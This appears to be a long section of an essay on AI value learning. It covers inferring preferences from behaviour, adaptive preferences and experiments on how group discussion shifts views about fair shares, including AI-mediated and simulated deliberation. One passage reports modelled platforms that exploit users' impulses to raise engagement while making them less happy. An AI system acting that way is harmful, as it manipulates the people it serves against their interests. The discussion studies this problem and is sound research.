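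People with settled views can also act against them. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) imagine a smart pantry that learns what to order from what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to buy only a few small bags. Because the Doritos always disappear, the pantry orders larger and larger bags. It predicts the owner's behaviour well, but the owner ends up eating more Doritos than they want to.

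They call this an inversion problem. The designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but has data only on behaviour. They compare it to sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to return. A submarine commander can turn that time into a distance only with a physical model of how sound travels through water. A designer likewise needs a psychological model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and collecting more behavioural data does not supply one.

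The best evidence they cite is an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. Facebook's Feed, which learned from users' past behaviour, ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, even after the researchers allowed for users' interest in the content. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which learn from more deliberate choices, did not show the same bias, and in a laboratory version of the task, time pressure increased the bias. Survey answers alone would be weak evidence, because people may not admit to favouring their own group. The other two findings make it more likely that the bias came from quick, automatic behaviour.

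A system that exploits impulses can look successful for a long time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform whose users have inconsistent preferences. In the model, some content changes steadily increase the time users spend on the platform while making them less happy, until they abruptly quit.

Experts make errors too, and these can do the most harm to people who are already badly off. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research showing that clinicians more often miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. An algorithm trained on clinicians' diagnoses will learn to miss these problems too.

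Developers can detect impulsive behaviour by comparing quick actions, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end. They can also survey a small sample of users about what they want, learn how the answers relate to clicks, and use that relationship to estimate what everyone else wants. But even the slowest recorded action may be partly automatic. Suppose a bias against some friends' posts is 20 points in clicks and 10 points in comments. To estimate what it would be after careful thought, developers must assume how the bias changes beyond the range of their data.

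This also complicates the response-time method in the last section, which gives quick answers the most weight because they suggest strong preferences. But a quick answer can also mean the person didn't think. Before using the method on questions about race or temptation, developers would need to check whether people stand by their fastest answers.

### Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

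A developer might hope that a sufficiently powerful system could work out people's goals and their mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough. They describe a person by a set of goals and a "planner", which turns goals into actions and includes all the person's biases:

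planner(goals) = behaviour

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, and for any behaviour and any goals, some planner would produce that behaviour from those goals. Suppose someone eats a large bag of crisps every night and says each morning that they regret it. Most people would conclude that this person wants to be healthy and has weak self-control. But the same behaviour also fits a person who wants both to eat the crisps and to complain about it, and who acts on those wants perfectly. It also fits a person who has no goals and follows a fixed routine, or one who wants the opposite of everything they do and always fails.

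In the proof, the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Whatever the AI system does, some goals that fit the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The strange explanations above need little more than that, so they are among the simplest available. Reversing both the goals and the planner also costs almost nothing. If the reversed planner flips the sign of any goals it receives and passes them to the original planner, then

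reversed planner(−goals) = planner(goals) = behaviour

We therefore can't tell a person's goals from their exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the strange ones because it must specify the size of every bias.

Developers therefore have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot establish these assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model includes one, that people's errors are random deviations from their true rewards. Treating considered answers as better evidence than clicks in the Facebook audit is another. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree, so the theorem is no reason to abandon value learning. It does mean that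 a developer who claims to have found people's real preferences in the data has also relied on normative assumptions.

### Missing information

People can also ask for the wrong thing because they don't know a relevant fact. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared what people said about their health with their diagnostic test results. Self-reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. People who don't know they have high blood pressure have no reason to ask for treatment.

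In the Pell Grant example, students who have never heard of the grant will not notice when the chatbot stops mentioning it, and they may even prefer the shorter answer. Labellers face a similar problem when they choose between a confident answer and a hesitant one without knowing which is true.

Developers can test for missing information by supplying it and asking again. They could tell some students that the grant exists and whether they qualify, then compare their choices with those of students they didn't tell. But developers have to choose which facts to supply and how to word them, and a one-sided selection can change answers without making people better informed.

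### People who have learned to expect little

Someone can know all the facts and still ask for less than they would if they had grown up with more. The philosopher Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox that cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguished it from deliberately changing one's desires, as a monk might. The fox's desires change without a decision, because the grapes are out of reach.

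People who have been deprived for years may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop hoping for what they cannot get. The economist Amartya Sen argued that this makes satisfaction a poor measure of how well off people are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although widows in the region were generally among the most deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who did not think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation.

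More recent Indian surveys show a similar mismatch. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, wealthier people in India tend to report more illness than poorer people, although mortality and life expectancy show that poorer people are less healthy. Adaptation is one possible explanation. Another is that wealthier people see doctors more often and so know about more of their illnesses. To address this problem, Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, compared older people's self-rated health with objective indicators of disability and illness. They found that the region where women lived generally had a significant effect on how they perceived their health.

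*Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites research showing that people's reports of their own health are stable and help predict who will die, even when researchers have other information. But a measure can work well within each group and still mislead in comparisons between groups, which maximin depends on. If poor people all rate their health two points too high, their ratings will be stable and will correctly show which poor people are sickest, but they will hide how much sicker poor people are than rich people.

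In the four-policy example, suppose members of Z are used to having little. Their reported satisfaction starts at 7 and rises by only a quarter of a point for each point of actual welfare. Members of X and Y report their welfare accurately.

| Policy | X reports | Y reports | Z reports | Z's actual welfare | Worst-off according to reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 7.25 | 1 | Y |
| B | 8 | 6 | 7.75 | 3 | Y |
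| C | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4 | Y |
| D | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 3.5 | X and Y |

Maximin now picks A, the worst policy for Z, because A has the highest minimum among the reports. The developers would believe they were protecting the worst-off, but they would be protecting Y. A floor of 3 would not help either, since Z's reports are well above it under every policy.

Adaptation also distorts the results of priority weighting, because it has shrunk Z's reported gains. Moving from A to B now seems to give Z 1 point instead of 4, while X and Y together still lose 13. The move is worthwhile only if Z's points count more than 13 times as much as other people's, rather than 3.25 times. Rules that compare gains are safer if adaptation raises all of Z's answers by the same amount.

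Plain comparisons avoid the problem of levels, since Z still ranks C first and A last. But if Z's members are like Elster's fox, their ranking can change too. Suppose that after years under A, they say they prefer it to anything else. All ten users would then rank A first, and any rule that respects unanimity would have to choose it.

Repeating or rewording the question doesn't reveal adaptation, because people who have adapted may answer consistently. Researchers can instead compare people's answers with facts about their lives, such as income or test results, or have everyone rate the same imaginary person. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues tried the second method after survey respondents in China reported having more say in government than respondents in Mexico did. When both groups rated the same fictional citizens, the Chinese respondents rated them more generously, and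 correcting for this reversed the order of the two countries. Developers could ask users to rate the help that a described person received from a chatbot. If groups rated the same case differently, that would show that they use the scale differently, but not whether adaptation is the reason.

### Repeating questions and asking for reasons

Testing each person's consistency takes many questions. A developer would need to repeat about 64 questions per person for agreement rates of 50% and 62.5% to differ by two standard errors. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the expense and suggest repeating a small subset of items. That should be enough to find questions that many people answer inconsistently, but not to judge individual annotators.

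Asking people for their reasons can reveal problems that asking the same question again would miss. One student may reject a paragraph about grants because "my parents are paying," which expresses a preference, while another rejects it because "people like me never get them," which expresses an expectation that may be false. Reasons can also show whether somebody who asks for equal shares cares about equality itself or is using it as a stand-in for concern for the poorest, a distinction the next section discusses.

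People often invent the reasons they give. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned its position when asked why. Reasons are therefore more useful for suggesting a check, such as telling the student about grant eligibility, than for settling what someone wants. Interpreting reasons is also slow and gives the interpreter influence over the result.

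### Harsanyi's "true" preferences

John Harsanyi, whose argument for utilitarianism appeared earlier, wanted to add up people's true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He distinguished these from manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism or envy.

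This definition deals with missing information and impulse. A system could predict what a patient would choose after learning about their blood pressure, or what the owner of the smart pantry would order when calm. But nobody can observe a choice made under Harsanyi's ideal conditions, so developers can check these predictions only against choices made under partly improved conditions, such as with more information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who want algorithms to infer more deliberate preferences, concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

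Adaptation is harder for this approach to handle. A widow who knows all the facts about her health may still consider it normal for women like her to be ill. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept informed preferences as a partial solution when people change their minds by learning facts or thinking harder, but argue that it fails when values themselves change, perhaps because of an oppressive or addictive environment. The new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so information doesn't determine which the system should follow.

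### Eliciting values instead of choices

Another approach is to ask people what matters in a situation instead of which response they prefer. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) developed one such method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A language model interviews each participant about a difficult question, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It summarises the participant's answer as a value, described by what a person acting on it would pay attention to. Participants then judge, for pairs of values, whether moving from one to the other would make someone wiser in that situation. The method combines these judgements into a "moral graph", which shows which values participants consider wisest in each context.

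The researchers tested it with 500 Americans and three divisive questions. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value did not come top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top although nobody had designated these women as experts. That is encouraging for a small group whose needs other people don't understand, because the group can persuade others without being a majority.

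An interview is much slower than a click, and the language model that summarizes it may change what the person meant. People can also agree that a chatbot should show compassion and still disagree about whether it should give a nurse information about a dangerous dose. Feeling well represented is weak evidence about adaptation, since people who expect little may be satisfied with a process that gives them little. The method looks better suited to writing general guidance than to measuring how much welfare each group gets.

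### Norms for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers stop treating preferences as the target. An AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those norms. They point out that RLHF labellers already work partly this way. When labellers judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, they apply a standard for assistants, which may differ from their private tastes.

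In their view, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what someone values and does not pretend to know which option is best when the options are hard to compare. It helps the person make an informed choice and lets their values develop without manipulating them. It also refuses to harm others. It would tell a student about the Pell Grant even if the student had shown no interest in it, then let the student decide.

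This approach can also protect small groups without measuring everyone's satisfaction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people most affected by a type of harm, partly because they often know more about it. In some cases, one group could have a veto. For example, copyright holders might be able to block a chatbot from reproducing their stories even if most users would enjoy them.

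However, people who expect little may also demand little in a negotiation. If members of Z have accepted poor medical advice for years, they may agree to a standard that preserves it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss requirements that could prevent this, such as a fair starting position or standards that nobody could reasonably reject, but somebody has to decide what is fair or reasonable. When people cannot agree at all, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to, but this raises the same difficulty because the designer has to predict those norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect agreement on norms to be easier than agreement on a single scale for comparing everyone's welfare. This seems plausible for minimum standards, such as warning about lethal doses, but less so for questions like abortion.

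### Who decides when an answer is wrong

Critics object that all these remedies are paternalistic, because they let someone other than the respondent decide how much an answer counts. A designer who believes that people want to be healthy can classify eating crisps as a mistake, while one who owns a crisp company can classify regretting it as the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem strengthens the objection, because nobody can tell from the behaviour alone which designer is right. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that there is no good reason to assume that people have rational, consistent preferences beneath their errors. If they are right, a designer who claims to recover such preferences may be creating them.

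The objection is particularly serious for adaptation, because discounting adapted preferences means giving less weight to the answers of people who already have the least influence. Outsiders can also misread these preferences. The philosopher Harriet Baber replied to Nussbaum that many of the women in Nussbaum's examples still wanted a better life, and that they had chosen the best option open to them and would have chosen a better one if it had existed. A developer who treats such choices as distorted would ignore good information about people's circumstances.

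One reply is that accepting every answer at face value is also a judgement. A developer who trains a feed on clicks assumes that impulses count as preferences, and a developer who compares satisfaction scores assumes that a 7 from a hungry person means the same as a 7 from a rich person. Developers can't avoid making assumptions, but that doesn't make every assumption acceptable.

A better reply is that developers can correct an estimate of how well off someone is without overriding what that person wants. In the table above, members of Z report a satisfaction of 7.25 under A but still rank C above A. Developers can use income or health records to correct the 7.25 and leave the ranking alone. The correction gives more weight to what Z's members say they want. Choosing the indicators takes judgement, but the choice is public, and members of Z can dispute it.

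Where the ranking itself seems distorted, developers can supply missing facts or let people try an alternative, then ask again and follow the new answer even if the developers dislike it. The owner of the smart pantry could set a weekly limit on Doritos and remain free to remove it. But the person who supplies the facts can steer the answer. This may have happened in Nussbaum's examples, since a government programme had encouraged the women to see their conditions differently.

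Some people will still ask for little even when they have the facts and better alternatives. They may be like Elster's monk or like his fox, and the designer cannot tell which from their answers. If an assistant can treat users separately, it can offer everyone the higher standard of help and let them decline it, so mistaking the monk for the fox does him little harm. When everyone must live under a single policy, as in the four-policy example, people cannot decline, and the designer has to decide whether to believe those who ask for little.

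## What group discussion does to views about fair shares

Discussion can bring stated preferences closer to underlying ones, because other people can supply facts and arguments a person would not have thought of alone. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative distortions*, describe the goal as "full-consideration" attitudes, which people would hold if they had unlimited information and time to reflect on it. They also describe the usual worries that people in a group may come to think alike, move towards an extreme, or give way to whoever dominates the conversation.

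A designer who asks the public how much priority the worst-off should get therefore has to choose between the answers people give before and after a discussion. Several experiments show how much these answers can differ.

### Pairs who divided money among strangers

In *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions*, Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021) asked 322 people to divide money among three strangers. Each problem included an allocation with the highest total, one with the smallest differences between recipients, and one that gave the poorest recipient the most. In one problem, the highest-total allocation gave the three recipients 200, 1,350 and 1,950 yen.

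Ueshima and Kameda's *Deliberation Enhances Endorsements of the “Maximin” Allocation* reports two studies of students at Hokkaido University in Japan, with 156 participants in the first and 166 in the second. Everyone first answered 40 problems alone. Some participants then met in pairs and had to agree on answers to 5 of the problems in the first study, or 12 in the second, while the others worked through the same number alone. Finally, everyone answered all 40 problems again alone.

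After talking to a partner, participants chose maximin more often and equality less often, while those who only reflected alone did not change in this way. The published coefficients imply that, compared with reflecting alone, discussion multiplied the odds of choosing maximin over equality by about 1.6 in the first study and 2.0 in the second. Someone who had previously chosen the two equally often would now choose maximin about 62% of the time in the first study and 66% in the second. The shift also appeared in problems that the pairs had not discussed, so participants were not just repeating what they had agreed on. It was still present when some members of the second study answered the same problems online five months later.

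The researchers conclude that some participants had chosen equality as a shortcut when they mostly cared about the poorest. In one recorded conversation that fits this conclusion well, a participant explained that they had basically minimised the differences, but reconsidered when the poorest recipient would get less than 200 yen, because they felt sorry for them. Somebody who cared only about equality would have no reason to make this exception.

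The conversations also give some idea of what changed people's minds. Pairs mentioned the lowest amount more often than the other two amounts, but how often they mentioned it did not predict how much their views changed. In the second study, the screen also showed a measure of inequality for each allocation. Participants moved further towards maximin if their pair had often mentioned the lowest amount and the inequality measure one directly after the other. Comparing the two may have helped people notice that equality and helping the poorest can conflict. This is a correlation, though, and the estimate was barely distinguishable from zero once the analysis included other patterns of conversation.

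Another explanation is that maximin is easier to defend out loud. A person who prefers smaller differences has to explain to their partner why the poorest recipient should get less, and may give up the position because they have no good answer. The five-month follow-up shows that the change was not mere politeness, but it does not show whether discussion gave people a new conviction or made them notice one they already held, since either could last five months.

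In the four-policy example, D makes everyone equal, but every group is better off under C. A more direct test than a conversation would be to tell people who choose D that it leaves Z with less than C does. Those who switch to C were probably using equality as a stand-in for helping the worst-off, while those who still prefer D value equality itself.

### Attention to the poorest before any discussion

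If equality is a shortcut for helping the poorest, people should pay attention to the poorest even without group discussion. *Economics of the community mechanism* summarizes a 2016 study of this by Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues, in which participants divided payoffs among three other people and chose lotteries for themselves. Participants who made the lowest payoff to others as high as possible (maximin) often chose lotteries with the best worst outcome, while those who preferred the highest total tended to choose riskier lotteries with higher average winnings. But both kinds of participants tended to look at the lowest payoff, and when they did, a brain region associated with taking other people's perspectives became more active.

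In *From risk to fairness*, a commentary on these experiments, Kappes, Kahane and Crockett (2016) point out that people who favour the highest total also pay attention to the worst-off, but use that information differently. The finding supports the idea that concern for the poorest is widespread, but attention alone does not show how much weight someone thinks the poorest should get.

Ueshima and Kameda (2021), in *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, tried to separate concern for the worst-off from concern about inequality by tracking how people moved a computer mouse. Thirty-six students made 48 choices for three strangers. One option always had the higher total, and the other had a higher minimum and smaller differences. Students chose the second option 73% of the time. Their choices were about 65 times as probable under a formula that traded the total against the minimum as under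 one that traded the average against the variance.

A typical choice took two seconds. After about half a second, a larger gap between the two minimums began to pull the cursor towards the option better for the poorest. Differences in inequality had no such effect until roughly halfway through the movement.

The result is less clear-cut than it looks, because options with a much higher minimum also tended to be much more equal (correlation 0.49). For a short time, a larger difference in inequality seemed to move the cursor towards the less equal option, which Ueshima and Kameda suspect is a statistical artefact. The screen also showed inequality as a Gini coefficient, a number between 0 and 1, which students may take longer to understand than an amount in yen.

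Thinking harder does not always lead people to maximin. Capraro, Corgnet and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares*, report evidence from the United States and India that deliberation moves people towards the highest total. The Japanese studies also found that people care less about differences after deliberating, but there people moved towards maximin instead.

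Whether people favor helping the poorest probably also depends on how much the group loses by it. Kappes and colleagues note that in Kameda's problems, the group lost fairly little under maximin. They doubt that people would still choose maximin if it barely helped the worst-off and greatly reduced everyone else's welfare, as in the earlier comparison of policies F and C. They also doubt that people would choose the highest total if it left someone in a terrible position. They suspect that a wider range of problems would reveal something closer to prioritarianism than to either rule.

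One later experiment, reported in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, did make participants choose between concentrating harm on one person and spreading a larger total over a group. They spread it 59% of the time, which added an average of 68 seconds of harm. Participants clearly preferred to protect the worst-off, but many choices went the other way.

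Many people who ask for equal shares therefore probably want to protect the poorest. These experiments did not test whether they would accept maximin no matter how much others lost.

### Ten minutes of chat between rich and poor

None of these participants had their own money at stake when they divided money among others. In *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026) studied groups in which equality was expensive for some members. They recruited 240 people in Lyon, mostly students, and put them in groups of five with randomly assigned positions.

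Each participant privately ranked seven ways of dividing money within their group of five. Under the most unequal division, members received 26.50, 16, 11, 5 and 1.50 euros, totaling 60. Under the most equal, everyone received 11, totaling 55. As the divisions became more equal, the two "rich" members received less and the two "poor" members received more, while the "median" member always received 11. Any member's ranking could determine what the group was paid, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

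In 35 of the groups, members then had ten minutes to discuss the allocations in a written chat. They ranked the allocations again after the chat, and a third time after the researchers had moved them into new groups, whose members they had no contact with. Instead of chatting, members of the other 13 groups saw how many people in their group had ranked each allocation first, then spent ten minutes writing an essay on the reasons for and against the allocations.

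Before the chat, 46% of participants put the most equal allocation first. That rose to 65% afterwards, then fell to 55% in the new groups. Support for the most unequal allocation fell from 40% to 20%, then rose to 32%. The essay writers' views changed much less.

Ferreira and colleagues also scored each full ranking. Seven allocations form 21 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs in which the participant prefers the more equal allocation. A score of 1 is therefore the most egalitarian ranking possible. (The notes under the paper's tables of scores say the reverse, but the formula and the results leave no doubt.)

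| Members | Before chat | After chat | New group | Before essay | After essay | New group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Rich | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Median | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Poor | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The rich members changed their rankings most during the chat, but later mostly reverted. The median members kept nearly all of their change, although the difference between their first ranking and their ranking in a new group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051).

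### Identity, comparison and persuasion

Ferreira and colleagues used the two treatments to divide the shift into three parts:

- Group identity is attachment to the people one has talked to. They assume that it disappears in a new group, so they measure it as the drop in the score between the second and third rankings.
- Social comparison is the wish to behave in a way that others would admire, once one knows what others do. Essay writers learned what others had chosen but heard none of their arguments, so the change in their scores measures this part.
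- Persuasion is the effect of other people's arguments. It is the part of the lasting change among people who chatted that exceeds the change among essay writers.

The first three columns of numbers below are the published estimates. The last column shows persuasion calculated directly from the average scores in the table above, as the change among people who chatted minus the change among essay writers.

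| Members | Identity | Comparison | Persuasion | Persuasion from average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.06 |
| Rich | 0.228 | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.020 | 0.069 | 0.125 | −0.02 |
| Poor | −0.011 | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

According to the published figures, identity accounts for about half of the overall shift and nearly three-quarters of the shift among rich members. It accounts for almost none of the shift among median members, where persuasion appears to be the largest factor.

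The average scores do not support that last result. Median members who chatted rose from 0.69 to 0.85 in a new group, and those who wrote essays rose from 0.56 to 0.74. The difference between the two changes is 0.16 − 0.18 = −0.02, so the averages show no effect of persuasion. Starting both treatments at 0.66, the average first score of all median members, gives about the published 0.125. This is defensible if the two treatments drew on similar people, and it makes the estimate less noisy. But only 13 median members wrote essays, and they started 0.13 below those who chatted, so most of the apparent persuasion could be that initial gap.

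Ferreira and colleagues call the split suggestive. Their estimates of persuasion and comparison are not statistically significant separately, but together they are significant for median members. It is reasonable to conclude that something other than group identity changed the views of people with no money at stake, but not that other people's arguments caused the change.

The chats give some independent evidence of persuasion. Groups made an average of 5.5 arguments about fairness or equality and 0.5 about the total payoff. Scores rose more in groups that made more fairness arguments, up to a point, and less in groups that made more arguments about the total. But groups whose members were already moving towards equality may have talked about it more.

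The estimate for identity could also be wrong. A rich member might need persuading again before giving up money to a new set of people, and the method would overstate identity by counting that as lost attachment. It would understate identity if some attachment carried over to the new group.

The experiment also cannot show whether participants favored equality or maximin (paying the poorest member as much as possible), because the most equal allocation is also the maximin one. The poorest member's payment rises with each step toward equality, from 1.50 to 11 euros. Adding an allocation that paid the poorest member 11.50 and the richest 20 would have separated the two aims. The cost of equality was also moderate. Moving from the most unequal allocation to the most equal took 20.50 euros from the rich members and gave 15.50 to the poor ones, so about a quarter of the money taken was lost.

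Luck alone decided who was rich, which may be why arguments for equality dominated the chats. Ferreira and colleagues note that participants had no opportunity to argue about effort or merit. Every group also had equal numbers of rich and poor participants, which is rare outside a laboratory.

### When groups can choose a floor

The groups that Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer studied could choose a general rule that combined a high average with a guaranteed minimum, which the Japanese pairs and the Lyon groups could not. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested Rawls's prediction that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree unanimously on the difference principle. In this line of experiments, groups discussed several principles for distributing income before they knew what their own income would be. Most groups chose a guaranteed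 minimum, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income, as the difference principle requires.

Wolf and Lenger (2013) found a similar result in *Choosing Inequality*, where participants voted on rules of distribution and generally accepted stark inequality as long as there was a strong income floor.

These findings fit the Japanese ones better than they first seem to. Suppose someone wants the highest average with a floor of 3, and so chooses B from the four policies. If an experimenter removes B, they choose C, because A leaves Z below the floor and D has a lower average. The experimenter would record this choice as a vote for maximin. The student who stopped minimising differences when the poorest recipient would get less than 200 yen also seems to have had something like a floor in mind.

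A designer who wants to learn how much priority people give the worst-off should therefore include compromises among the options. Experiments that offer only extremes can show that people want to protect the poorest but will exaggerate how strongly they want to.

### Groups that already agree

Discussion could make people more extreme if they mostly hear their own opinions repeated. Jachimowicz and Puppe, in *Deliberation in group decisions*, tested this with both like-minded and mixed groups. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, a preprint that appears to report the same experiment, 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Some groups had to decide unanimously, and others used the median of their members' votes.

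Discussion made choices more moderate in every condition. The effect was strongest for selfish participants in mixed groups, but even groups of only selfish people made less extreme choices than their members had made alone. The effect disappeared when participants went back to deciding individually.

The change in views also mostly disappeared for the rich members in Lyon, while the median members there and the students in Japan kept their new views. The simplest explanation is that people go back to their old choices when the new ones cost them money. There is some evidence that this isn't a general rule, since Weidinger and colleagues found that many people who had chosen a principle behind the veil of ignorance kept it even when switching would have benefited them.

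### Discussion before a majority vote

The effects of discussion also depend on what follows it. *Discussion and Fairness in a Laboratory Voting Experiment* (Woon, Jang and colleagues, 2023) studied 80 people who voted in groups of five. In the simpler task, each group chose between equal payments and an allocation that gave three members more and two members less. Some groups could chat for 75 seconds first.

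Among the people who would gain from inequality, 44.6% voted for equal payments without the chat and 66.7% with it. The share of groups that chose equality rose only from 80.0% to 86.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. This share had little room to rise, because equality won if at least one of the three potential winners voted for it.

In the harder task, there were five unequal allocations, each favouring a different majority, and one equal allocation. Groups that could not chat chose equality 99.2% of the time, while those that could chose it 71.9% of the time. About the same share of individual votes went to equality either way, so the chat did not make people less generous. Instead, it let three people coordinate against the other two. Without it, members of a potential majority could not agree on which unequal allocation to support, and everyone got nothing if no option won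 a majority by the second vote, so the equal allocation was the obvious safe choice.

The messages support this explanation. About 61% were a single letter naming an allocation, and very few mentioned fairness or any other principle. In Lyon, by contrast, participants exchanged reasons and then ranked the options in private.

For value learning, this is an argument against letting a group discuss policies and then adopting whatever its majority supports. In the four-policy example, X and Y could use the discussion to agree to outvote Z. Collecting private answers afterward would not by itself protect Z, but it would give people less reason to use the discussion to build a coalition.

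### A language model as mediator

Thousands of users cannot all talk to one another. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have therefore built a system in which a language model finds common ground between people who never meet. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the main experiments in 2024, and several of the same researchers discuss its prospects and problems in Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

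Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predicted rankings. Members then rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system produces revised statements, and the members vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

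Tessler and colleagues found that participants endorsed the system's statements more than those written by human mediators, and preferred the versions revised after a round of criticism. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted opinions in proportion to how many people held them, while the revised ones gave minority opinions somewhat more weight. Results were similar in a demographically representative UK sample.

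The extra weight for minorities sounds promising for the worst-off, but holding a minority opinion is different from being badly off. A wealthy minority that opposes a tax would get the same boost as Z. The voting rule also uses only rankings, so it ignores how much is at stake for each person. Tessler and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that strengths of preference are hard to compare and easy to exaggerate. (An earlier version by Bakker and colleagues did combine predicted strengths of agreement, and the next section covers it.)

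Tessler and colleagues also concede that participants cannot easily check how a language model turned their opinions into a statement, and that this could undermine the result's legitimacy. They propose building fairness rules into the system and monitoring whether it follows them.

A more basic difficulty is that people can agree on a statement without agreeing on shares. X and Z might both endorse "the assistant should be useful to everyone and protect vulnerable users", even though X has policy A in mind and Z has policy C. Criticism can expose such vagueness, but selecting statements for the widest agreement also favors keeping it. The method would be more useful for choosing a welfare rule if participants had to agree on a specific trade-off, such as a minimum standard for medical advice.

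### Discussions simulated by language models

Having language models play the participants instead of people would be even cheaper. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with six language models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They gave the models descriptions of 640 imaginary Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and compared the models' answers to eight policy questions with national surveys.

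With the main model, the simulated groups' answers differed from those of the corresponding real demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. When the surveys showed that one group supported a position more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons. The model also made people within a group too similar. Two simulated people with the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers to the original questionnaire 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people. This is a serious fault if the aim is to find individuals whom a policy serves badly.

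Jang and colleagues then put six simulated people in a discussion, three on each side, for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% changed their position. The transcripts looked like good discussions, with participants giving reasons and responding to one another. But when the researchers repeated the exercise without letting participants see one another's contributions, the groups ended up with nearly the same division of opinion in five of the six models. Other language models rated these isolated monologues at least as highly as the discussions for their reasoning, respect and concern for the common good.

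The Japanese experiment had a similar control condition, in which people reflected without a partner and did not shift towards maximin. The simulated participants changed their views whether or not anybody talked to them, so their changes are poor evidence of what a human discussion would do. The changes also depended heavily on wording, since adding one line that repeated a simulated person's starting position sharply reduced how often that person changed sides.

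In a final test, Jang and colleagues based the simulated people on 498 respondents to a 2017 Korean consultation about two nuclear reactors. The simulation did not reproduce the human participants' initial opinions or how those opinions changed. The researchers conclude that simulated discussions may be useful for finding arguments and perspectives, but do not represent the public. A designer could use them to prepare a briefing for human participants, for example, but not to decide how much weight Z should get.

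### Answers from before or after the discussion

Ferreira and colleagues end by asking whether policy should follow the preferences people express before or after reflection and dialogue. For a designer, the answer depends on what the preferences are used for. Choosing among the four policies requires knowing how much each one benefits each person and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

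There is a good case for using people's answers from after a discussion to decide how to weigh the worst-off. The Japanese students changed their minds after comparing two aims that are easy to confuse, applied the distinction to new problems and still held the new view months later. Reflecting alone did not have this effect, so giving people more time may not be enough. The case is strongest when the discussion corrects a mistake that anyone can verify. Someone who moves from D to C after learning that every group is better off under C has a better-informed preference, but moving from A to C is a value judgement, which is not right just because it came later.

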